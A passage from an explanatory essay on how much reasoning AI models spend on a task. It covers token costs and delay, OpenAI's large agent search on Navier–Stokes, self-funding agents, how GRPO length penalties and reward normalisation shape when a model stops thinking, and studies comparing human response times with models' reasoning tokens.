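Rising costs alone are therefore a poor explanation for why the Nairobi students responded so little to the bonus. If their errors had fallen as n^(−1/2), the cost of effort would have had to grow with roughly the 13th or 14th power of effort to produce an elasticity of 0.07. It is more likely that extra thought improved their answers little, or that they wanted to be right whatever the bonus.

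If the price c falls 13-fold, the best n rises about 5.5-fold (13^(2/3)), and the buyer's bill for each task falls to 43 per cent of what it was. Under the range of yearly price declines in *The Price of Progress*, the best n rises between 2.9-fold and 4.6-fold in a year.

But Epoch AI's estimate is the cost of reaching a score, which falls when a model needs fewer tokens as well as when each token is cheaper. If the whole 13-fold fall came from models doing the same work with a thirteenth of the tokens, the best number of tokens would fall to 43 per cent of its earlier level. The chance of error and the bill would be the same as in the first case. The number of tokens can therefore fall while the amount of useful search rises, so it is a poor way to compare effort across generations of models.

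The example also leaves out delay. Suppose someone who earns $60 an hour waits for the answer, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Each thousand tokens then costs 33 cents in waiting time, 33 times the price of the tokens. With $100 at stake, the best amount of reasoning falls from 292,000 tokens to about 28,000. Most of the cost of a machine's thinking can therefore be the cost of a person's time. The waiting cost falls if the person does something else in the meantime, or if several copies of the model share the work.

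The example also depends heavily on three further assumptions. The first is that errors keep falling as the reasoning gets longer, though in real models the gains can level off or reverse. The second is that the buyer knows how quickly errors fall. The third is that somebody chooses n with S in mind, which a model with a stopping rule learned in training may not do, even if its developers penalized length in its reward.

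### Who pays?

A customer or an employee of the company that runs the model usually decides how much search to buy, so human responses to incentives still affect how much the model searches, even if the model itself doesn't respond to incentives.

Unlike a student in Nairobi, the buyer can raise an effort setting or ask for a hundred samples in a few seconds without getting tired. The nearest human comparison may be the card experiment in Basel, where searching further took only a keypress. The buyer may also be as optimistic as the researchers whose forecasts Enke and colleagues collected, and pay for extra search that improves the answer very little. Both comparisons are conjectures until someone tests them on people who buy computing.

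Sometimes the person who chooses the effort doesn't pay for it. A customer with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for another long answer, so the wait is the only reason to economise. The provider pays for the computing, and it usually limits how much each customer can use. *AI #188* mentions that OpenAI changed its subscription tiers and cut some of these limits in autumn 2026. The limits then act as a stopping rule for the whole system, based on the provider's finances rather than the answer's value to the customer.

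OpenAI, as the operator, made these choices in the largest search that it has described in detail. In September 2026, it used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, and that the solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

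The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on this problem, an average of 13 million each. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. A human mathematician can't put that much work into a problem, however much it is worth.

OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. Simon Willison, a software developer, got the same figure by applying GPT-6 Astra's public price to the 300 billion output tokens the agents used on all the problems they attempted. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's own cost is unknown because it used a stronger internal model.

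On either figure, the search would have lost a lot of money for anyone who wanted only the prize, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim it. The company says it wanted to evaluate its new model and inform the world about the pace of progress. It had also heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. The stakes that explain the size of the search were therefore the company's, and a calculation based on the $1 million prize would have predicted a much smaller search.

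OpenAI's staff also chose which problems the agents worked on. Staff first spread the agents over all the open prize problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach and moved agents to it from the other prize problems. Under the cost-benefit rule, the prize was still worth the same, but the expected gain from another hour of search had risen.

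The token bill may also leave out some of the human thinking behind the result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool and has questioned how the company reached the result so quickly. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

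### Agents that would pay for their own computing

An AI system could in principle earn the money for its own search. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a system that sells its work online, keeps the income in a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to rent computing. It can fund itself if its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating costs:

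E[R] ≥ inference + tools + cloud hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

For an agent that pays to run its own model, S and c would again belong to the same party, as they did for the students. Money it spent on a longer search would not be available for hosting, savings or starting another copy, so the agent would have an opportunity cost much like the one Kurzban and colleagues describe.

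The budget would limit the agent's search, but the agent might not spend it well. A system that had learned to reason at the same length whatever its balance would keep doing so until the money ran out. Over time, the agents still running would tend to be those that spent less than they earned, so spending could be kept down without any agent having a reason to economise. But it would be kept down only enough for agents to stay solvent, and a profitable agent could still afford a very large search.

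Who owns the wallet also matters. Qu and colleagues consider agents that each keep their own income, share one wallet with their developer, or pay the developer part of their surplus. If the wallet is shared, the developer loses money whenever the agent searches too long, and can withdraw the funds. They expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first.

There is little evidence that agents can support themselves. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a different system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent that earned $200 a week and cost a dollar an hour to run continuously would have $32 left, before paying for hosting, tools or failed attempts. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which an agent completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. Models have improved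 greatly since then, but in November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it tried on its own work tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it sets for employees. Qu and colleagues say most agents still depend on a human sponsor for their computing.

### Machine budgets run out too

The sponsor's resources are also limited. Even OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, gave up whatever its agents might have found on the other prize problems when it moved them to Navier–Stokes. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

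Unlike a person's capacity to think, the supply of computing can grow. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, although it expects some of the conditions behind that growth to fade. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Demand has grown as well. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026, according to He and colleagues. One service may not represent the whole market, but growth of this kind can keep computing scarce even as each answer gets cheaper.

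Spending more money also helps less when each step of a search depends on the one before. Under Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, if a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of parallel machines can make the whole job more than ten times faster. The Navier–Stokes search had steps that had to happen in sequence. OpenAI started the agents from the Euler solution, which had taken about 50 hours to find. After the agents had a proof, translating it into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

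Agents that work together also spend part of their effort on coordination. He et al. compare them to employees of a firm, who have to share information and settle disagreements, and count the tokens used for this as a separate cost. The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each. OpenAI also used a separate tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Doubling the number of agents therefore doubles the bill but may not double the amount of useful search.

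## How does a trained model learn when to stop thinking?

Budgets and context windows limit how long a model can search, but a reasoning model can also stop by itself by producing a special token that marks the end of its reasoning. It then writes its answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including this marker. Training shapes these probabilities and therefore shapes when the model stops. A model can search longer for higher stakes only if training has made the marker less likely when more is at stake.

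### Early networks that learned to halt

In 2016, well before reasoning models existed, the computer scientist Alex Graves published adaptive computation time, a method that lets a neural network learn how much computation to use. He applied it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and ordinarily do the same amount of work on each. Graves let the network repeat its computation on an item and added a small unit that produced a number between 0 and 1 after each repetition. When these numbers added up to almost 1, the network moved on to the next item. He also added a penalty for repetitions, called a "ponder cost", to the error that training minimised, so an extra repetition was worthwhile only if it reduced the error by more than the penalty it added. The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty, which Graves had to choose by hand.

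In 2021, Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell of DeepMind introduced PonderNet. After each step, the network halts with a probability that it has learned. Training pulls the overall pattern of halting times towards one that the researchers specify in advance. If they specify a one-in-five chance of halting at each step, training pulls the average towards five steps.

Both methods applied the same penalty per step to every input, so the networks could learn that some inputs needed more steps, but not that some mattered more.

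### How reinforcement learning changes the length of reasoning

Most reasoning models have no separate halting unit. Developers often train them with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of training works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question and about 144,000 maths questions. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random, so some are longer than others.
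2. A program gives each answer a reward. DeepSeek used a second model to do the scoring, but developers of reasoning models now often use an automatic checker.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the others in its group.
4. The algorithm makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the one that ended the reasoning.

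The advantage is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread.

If a model is right more often when it double-checks a calculation than when it stops before the check, then over many rounds of training the algorithm makes checking more likely and stopping at that point less likely. The trained model may then behave as if it had weighed the benefit of the check against the extra thinking it requires, even though it makes no such comparison when someone uses it.

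Reasoning can also get longer for reasons unrelated to its benefits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, gave steadily longer answers as it trained. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that part of this growth may have come from a detail in the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 2,000 tokens and the other 6,000, GRPO discourages each token of the longer answer only a third as strongly. The model therefore drifts towards long wrong answers.

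Liu and colleagues removed this division by length and the division by the standard deviation, then trained a small model on high-school competition problems. The model's answers did not keep getting longer, and its wrong answers on benchmarks became much shorter. All five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older training algorithm, also divided by length. Some models may therefore have stopping habits that nobody intended.

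The way developers handle short and long attempts during training can also affect how long a model thinks. When the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model, the median attempt at a task took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2 per cent took more than an hour, and Reflection discarded attempts that passed a deadline (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). DeepSeek had to correct for too many short attempts when it trained a recent model (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Short attempts finish first, so they dominate the early stages of training unless the developers discard some of them.

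### Putting a price on tokens

To keep reasoning from getting too long, developers often add a length penalty, which reduces the reward with each additional token. A carelessly set penalty can make a model worse. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trained a small reasoning model on 2,470 competition problems with a simple length penalty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model's average answer shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, but its accuracy fell from 81.2 to 76.1 per cent. Similar training without a penalty raised accuracy to 85.1 per cent.

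Peng and colleagues trace part of the damage to the way GRPO compares answers. In the reward they analyse, a right answer earns 1 minus the penalty and a wrong answer earns 0. Let p be the share of answers in a group that are right, L the average length of the right answers, and γ the penalty per token. Before the division by the standard deviation, a right answer of length ℓ has an advantage of

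(1 − p) − γ × (ℓ − p × L)

The formula compares ℓ with p × L, but a fair comparison would use L, the length of the other right answers. The product is smaller than L because the wrong answers pull the average down. If a quarter of the answers are right and the right ones average 6,000 tokens, the formula treats a right answer of exactly 6,000 tokens as 4,500 tokens too long. The distortion is largest on hard problems, where long reasoning is most likely to be necessary.

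Their solution is to compare the lengths of right answers only with each other and to multiply the penalty by the share of answers that are right, so each extra token is penalised less when a problem is hard. With this penalty, the model got 85.0 per cent of the grade-school problems right, using 1,211 tokens on average. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, it got 26.5 per cent right, compared with 23.3 per cent under the simple penalty.

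Other training methods also adjust to difficulty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an adaptive length penalty that penalizes each token more heavily on questions the model usually gets right. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists further methods, including ThinkPrune, which gradually lowers the maximum number of tokens during training. Budget forcing works after training. The software cuts the reasoning off at a limit, or adds the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped.

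However, a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to how much a mistake would matter. A length penalty that shrinks as problems get harder would teach a model to reason longer about a very hard puzzle that may matter to nobody than about an easy drug-dose calculation where a mistake could kill someone.

### What normalised rewards do to stakes

Under GRPO with no length penalty, giving larger rewards for more important tasks has no effect, so a developer can't use them to teach a model about stakes. Suppose the model writes four answers and two are right. If a right answer earns 1, the rewards are (1, 1, 0, 0). Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (1, 1, −1, −1). If a right answer earns 100, the mean and standard deviation are both 50, so the advantages are the same and the task changes the model in the same way.

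With a length penalty, the size of the reward does matter. Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. One of each has 2,000 tokens, the other two have 6,000 each, and the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the rewards after the penalty are 0.8 and 0.4 for the right answers and −0.2 and −0.6 for the wrong ones. The table gives the advantages for this reward and larger ones.

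| Reward for a right answer | Right, short | Right, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Gap between short and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1.30 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.96 | −0.96 | −1.04 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.008 |
| 100, with the penalty also 100 times larger | 1.30 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1.30 | 0.74 |

Raising the reward 100-fold makes the pressure for brevity about 93 times weaker. If the penalty also rises 100-fold, the pressure stays the same, because only the ratio of reward to penalty matters, as in the rule for rational metareasoning. Weaker pressure does not by itself make the reasoning longer. The reasoning will lengthen only on tasks where longer answers are more likely to be right, and in this example short and long answers are equally accurate.

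The effect of stakes disappears again when all four answers are right. The reward for correctness is the same for every answer, so subtracting the mean removes it. Only the small differences in reward due to length remain, and dividing by their standard deviation scales them up. The short answers get an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, whether a right answer earns 1 or 100. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns that GRPO can discourage right answers just for being longer than average, and sets its penalty low enough that a typical good answer rarely suffers.

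The same thing happens when all the answers are wrong. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small extra reward for making predictions. When every attempt in a group failed at the main task, GRPO stretched this extra reward. The agents' performance collapsed at every reward size tested across a tenfold range, with no clear difference between sizes.

This is a particular problem for important tasks, where rare failures matter most. Suppose a model fails at a task once in a thousand attempts. About 94 per cent of groups of 64 answers will contain no failure, and each of these groups pushes the model towards shorter reasoning, however serious a failure would be. In most of the remaining groups, a single wrong answer gets a large negative advantage of about −8. The algorithm therefore responds to rare failures, but about equally strongly whether a failure is trivial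 or disastrous.

### Variants that preserve the scale of rewards

Dr. GRPO, the corrected method that Liu and colleagues propose, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantage of the short right answer is then 0.7 when a right answer earns 1 and 50.2 when it earns 100. The gap between short and long answers is 0.4 in both cases, but the gap between right and wrong answers grows from 1 to 100. Important tasks, which earn larger rewards, therefore change the model more. If a habit helps on an important task but hurts on an unimportant one, the model tends to keep it. This effect depends on some tasks earning more than others. Multiplying every reward by 100 would have little effect, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each update by the typical size of recent ones.

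*TRiMS* (2026) still divides by the standard deviation, but calculates it over the whole batch, which contains answers to many questions. If a batch contained only the groups with rewards of 1 and 100, the highest advantage would be about 0.016 in the first group and 1.16 in the second. The more important task would then dominate training, and the model might learn almost nothing from the other.

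Both methods were designed to fix problems in training, not to teach a model about stakes. Liu and colleagues wanted to stop GRPO from giving extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If only one answer in 64 is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. GRPO weights questions by how often the model succeeds at them, regardless of how much the developer values success. *TRiMS* made its change to keep training stable when right answers are rare.

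Researchers disagree about whether to keep the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as a way to adapt the size of each update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when the scores were noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Developers may not notice that this choice also determines whether their models can learn about stakes, because results on the usual tests hardly depend on it when every task carries the same reward.

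Even if training preserves the scale of the rewards, a model can't match its reasoning length to a task's importance unless it can tell which tasks are important. In the earlier example of a buyer choosing how much reasoning to pay for, the best length was about 14,000 tokens for a task worth $1 and 292,000 for a task worth $100. If the two kinds of task are equally common and look the same to the model, the single length with the highest average value is about 185,000 tokens, which is far too long for the $1 tasks and too short for the $100 tasks.

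Training of this kind can therefore teach a model to stop later when more is at stake, but only if the ratio of reward to length penalty varies between tasks and the prompts indicate which tasks have a higher ratio.

### Effort settings teach a response to price

Effort settings meet both conditions, although the number in the prompt represents the effort a user wants and says nothing directly about stakes. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each training prompt begins with an effort level b between 1 and 100. The deduction for length is

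k(b) × (reasoning tokens / reference length), where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, k₀ is the penalty at that level, and τ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the effort level rises. The algorithm compares answers only with others written at the same effort level, so it never compares a long answer at level 90 with a short one at level 20.

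DeepSeek defines the preferred length as the point where one more token raises the chance of a right answer by as much as the penalty for that token. This is the rational metareasoning rule with the stakes, or the value of a right answer, fixed at 1 and the penalty varying. Only the ratio of the stakes to the penalty matters, so raising the effort level by τ, which cuts the penalty per token to 37 per cent of its previous value, changes the preferred length as much as making a right answer 2.7 times as valuable. The effort setting therefore works like a stakes setting on a logarithmic scale, but the user has to judge what the stakes are.

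If the benefit of each extra token shrinks exponentially, the preferred length rises linearly with the effort level. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, since the instruction to try harder may also change how the model reasons. When it raised the effort level from 25 to 100, the average answer became 2.0 to 3.1 times longer across eight benchmarks. The total length penalty is also capped. Once an answer is long enough to reach the cap, further tokens don't increase the penalty, so it no longer encourages the model to stop.

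Reflection's method for Beam combines a length penalty with a budget. The effort setting determines how many tokens an attempt may use, and an attempt that runs out earns no reward for correctness. The model therefore learns both to save tokens and to finish within the budget. For its earlier V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different levels of effort, each with its own length penalty and maximum length (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It then trained a single model to imitate them. DeepSeek's guide to the settings suggests answering without extended reasoning for "emergency reactions" and using the middle setting for "medium-risk decisions", so it too leaves the user to judge the risk.

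Studies of different models disagree about what an effort setting does. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that it acts like a fixed multiplier on computation, even on easy tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found only modest changes in length and interprets the setting as an upper limit. Differences in training, such as those between Beam's budget and DeepSeek's penalty, could explain part of the disagreement.

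A developer could use DeepSeek's method to teach a model about stakes directly, by stating in the prompt how much a right answer is worth and lowering the penalty per token as that value rises. In the recipes described here, the penalty depends instead on the requested effort or on how often the model succeeds. If a model trained in one of these ways reasons longer when a prompt mentions danger to lives, the extra reasoning probably has another cause. For example, the training problems that sounded important may also have been harder, or the model may be imitating how people write about serious decisions.

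### What models inherit from human text

Before reinforcement learning begins, a model has usually learned to predict huge amounts of text, much of it written by people. Developers call this a base model. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "Aha!" and "wait" and went back to check its work. One answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

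Reinforcement learning may add less than it appears to. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that base models already contain patterns of internal activity that lead them to backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. But other studies in the review find that it can produce new solutions, especially if the model has already learned the component skills.

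A model's written reflection may also improve its answers less than it appears to. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which reflection mostly confirmed the answer the model had already reached. A model that writes "let me double-check" may have learned to imitate careful people without learning when checking is useful.

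Human text is also an incomplete record of when people stop thinking. A published proof leaves out most of the false starts, and a student who gives up because they are tired rarely writes that down. A model that imitates such texts may stop reasoning where a person would have, without the tiredness or deadline that stopped the person. Measuring how much of a model's behaviour comes from this imitation would be difficult, because recent training text also includes answers written by other AI systems.

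Models can also pick up habits from their predecessors. Before Beam's main reinforcement learning, Reflection trained it on examples of reasoning from an earlier version, filtered for correctness and quality. The filter removes bad answers but may keep a correct one that took twice as long as necessary.

### Where human stopping rules come from

People also begin with stopping rules that they didn't work out for themselves. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, according to which an animal should leave a patch of food when the rate at which it finds food there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including time spent travelling. Natural selection may have produced only rough approximations to this optimal rule. Psychologists have applied the same idea to people searching their memory or looking for information.

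Suppose each bush holds 100 berries, an animal finds 100 × (1 − e^(−t/10)) of them in t minutes, and the next bush is five minutes away. The animal does best by leaving after 8.6 minutes, when it is finding about 4.2 berries a minute. If the bushes are 20 minutes apart, it should stay for 15 minutes.

If every bush held 1,000 berries, the best time to leave would still be 8.6 minutes, because the other bushes would also be ten times as rewarding. Similarly, multiplying all the rewards in training by the same number changes little. But if only one bush held 1,000 berries and the rest held 100, the animal should stay at that bush for about 32 minutes. An animal can compare one bush with others it has visited, whereas GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same question.

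The high bonus in Nairobi was like the single rich bush, because little else the students could have done that day would have paid as well. Yet they thought only 39 per cent longer. A foraging rule could explain this if the students felt they were making no progress, because an animal should leave even the richest bush once it stops finding berries.

People also learn from experience how hard to work. In 1992 the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that when effort repeatedly leads to a reward, effort itself becomes less unpleasant, and people then work harder at other tasks too. He called this learned industriousness. In an earlier experiment he ran with Fred Masterson, students who first had to work on difficult problems persisted longer at a later task and cheated less.

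A similar transfer occurred in the opposite direction when Peng and colleagues trained a model with a simple length penalty. The model trained only on competition problems, but its answers to grade-school problems became 75 per cent shorter.

Evolved human rules and learned machine rules therefore differ only partly. People adjust inherited tendencies through experience, much as reinforcement learning adjusts the habits a reasoning model picked up from text. A larger difference is that people keep adjusting while they work. If Kurzban and colleagues are right about effort, an attractive new alternative can make people stop sooner. A model's length penalty applies only during training, so if the price of computing rose tenfold overnight, the model would reason for just as long until someone changed its settings or retrained it.

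## Do models and people spend their effort on the same problems?

A reasoning model learns when to stop reasoning from training and from human text, and developers rarely try to make it divide its effort the way people do. Researchers can check whether it does so anyway by giving people and models the same problems and comparing how long the people take with how many reasoning tokens the models write. A close match would make it more tempting to apply human findings about effort, including those about stakes, to AI.

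### Seconds and tokens

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and three co-authors published the best-known comparison in PNAS in November 2025. They used seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, two logic tasks, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid. The team counted the models' tokens instead of timing the models because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

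De Varda (2025) compared the time people spent on problems with the number of tokens the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used on them. Within a task, problems that took people longer also tended to take the model more tokens, with an average correlation of 0.57 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Across tasks, the correlation between average time and average tokens was 0.97. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and ARC puzzles took the most.

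The correlation of 0.57 within tasks is more informative than the 0.97 across tasks. It means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times within a task. The 0.97 comes from only seven points, and even if those seven tasks were a random sample of reasoning tasks, a standard confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to almost 1. Two systems can also both spend longer on a grid puzzle than on a sum without being very similar. Pooling every problem from all seven tasks gives a correlation of 0.92, but most of that probably comes from the same large differences between tasks.

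In *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, Davidson (2025) also found that three frontier models wrote more reasoning for the decisions that took people longer.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) uses a task in which the form of a problem gives no clue to its difficulty. With syllogisms, a model might learn that certain kinds are hard and write more about them without searching any harder. The 120 people and seven reasoning models in the study read the beginning and end of a short story and chose between two explanations of what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

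People take longer over longer texts, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people's times with models' token counts. The correlations then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The best model accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in people's times, or 35 per cent of what any model could have explained given how inconsistent those times are. The same stories were also difficult for both people and models. People chose correctly 82.5 per cent of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing.

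Some of this match may not come from training models to reason. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, had a correlation of 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Does the extra reasoning do anything?

Critics of the PNAS paper accept the correlations but doubt they show that models and people reason in the same way. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue that if tokens measure useful work, changing the number of tokens should change accuracy. They ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks, at settings from high effort to no written reasoning, and accuracy barely changed on five. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit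 numbers as double-digit ones, although people took longer to add the double-digit ones.

Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write longer solutions to harder problems just because the examples they learned from did. If so, a model could write more on a hard problem without needing to.

In another letter, Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, as a bird and a car might. Y. Hu argued in a further letter that the written reasoning may help a model produce the text that follows without recording the computation behind the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study that supports Hu's argument. It found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the reasoning steps in open reasoning models had very little effect on the answers to maths questions.

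De Varda and colleagues replied to all three letters. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, a later paper by Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang, summarises the exchange. De Varda's group defends the match as a similarity in how much effort different problems demand, and doesn't claim that people and models go through the same steps. On this view, the text need not accurately record the computation, just as people's descriptions of their own thinking can be wrong even though their response times are informative. Critics had also pointed to lengthy reasoning about sums as simple as 2 + 2. De Varda's group answered that reasoning does get longer with complexity, but that even a trivial problem takes some minimum number of tokens.

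The test by Vankov and colleagues is strongest where they removed the reasoning completely, because that is a large change. But it can't show much on problems that a model already gets right, since extra reasoning can't improve accuracy there. Arthur found that raising the effort setting of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, increased its accuracy from 53.8 to 69.2 per cent on the third of stories that people found hardest, but made no clear difference on the easiest third. Extra tokens can therefore be useful on some problems and wasted on others, and a correlation with human response time doesn't show which tokens were useful.

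### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang asked whether the match with people depends on how much effort a user requests. If low effort made a model think too little and high effort made it think too much, the match might be best at medium effort. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles because those depend heavily on visual skills.

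The match between models' and people's effort hardly changed with the effort setting. The correlation between tasks was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high, and the order of tasks from least to most demanding stayed the same. Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model, but each stayed about the same at all three settings.

They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the results were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect on the match as if it had one. By convention, moderate evidence requires a ratio of at least 3, so the test was inconclusive. It had only 12 data points, one for each combination of model and task. The correlations between tasks are based on only six points, and the same standard calculation gives a correlation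 of 0.89 a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.99.

A larger problem is that the effort setting did not change the models' effort much. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The setting made more difference on some of the tasks that needed more reasoning, but its effect was still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang say that a stable match is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the reasoning. For arithmetic, at least, their result shows little more than that similar token counts have similar correlations.

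They interpret this failure to mean that the setting caps how much the model may write, while training has already fixed how it divides its effort between problems. They support the second part with an earlier study of distillation, in which a smaller model learns by imitating a larger one's written reasoning. The smaller models produced reasoning that looked similar, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger ones. Reinforcement learning may therefore contribute something that imitation doesn't.

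The ceiling interpretation does not fit every model. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and token use on 200 problems in maths, coding and science. The current version includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at several settings.

| Subject | Average tokens, medium effort | Average tokens, highest effort | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,739 | 4,501 | 2.6 times |
| Science | 4,043 | 11,962 | 3.0 times |
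| Maths | 6,723 | 19,115 | 2.8 times |

At the higher setting, the short coding answers grew almost as much as the long maths answers, so the setting acted more like a multiplier than a ceiling. A higher ceiling should mainly lengthen answers that were close to the old one. Hu and Wang tested only two small open models from one family, and they caution against generalising to other reasoning models. But the order of the three subjects in the GPT-5.5 results is the same at both settings, which is consistent with their broader claim that training largely determines which problems get more effort.

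Hu and Wang also looked more closely at the sums that Vankov and colleagues had questioned, comparing easier and harder versions in four ways: addition or subtraction, with or without carrying, two numbers or three, and one digit or two. Across both models, all settings, and problems in digits and in words, the harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. In people, carrying made a clear difference only when the problem was in digits, and the larger model showed the same pattern. This is evidence against the idea that the models use a fixed template for every sum. The count of 47 covers only the direction of the differences, so it does not show that the increases were as large as in people.

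### Models that respond less to difficulty

Other models' token use follows difficulty less closely. Du and colleagues ranked 200 problems by how often models solved them. The OpenAI models they tested generally used more tokens on harder problems, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 tokens on each of roughly the 190 easiest, and its use then rose sharply towards its limit on the rest. Du and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which models differed widely in token use, so the contrast may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

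Models can also differ greatly in how much they reason overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting answered 82.5 per cent of the problems correctly with an average of 83,585 tokens. GPT-5.4 at medium effort answered 82.0 per cent correctly with 3,177 tokens, about a 26th as many. A correlation doesn't measure this difference, because multiplying every token count by 26 leaves the correlation unchanged.

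### Who keeps going when a problem isn't working out?

People and models may agree on which problems are hard but behave differently once they are stuck. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) separated agreement about difficulty from behavior when stuck by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The data came from the PNAS study and the human experiments that study drew on, and covered six open reasoning models.

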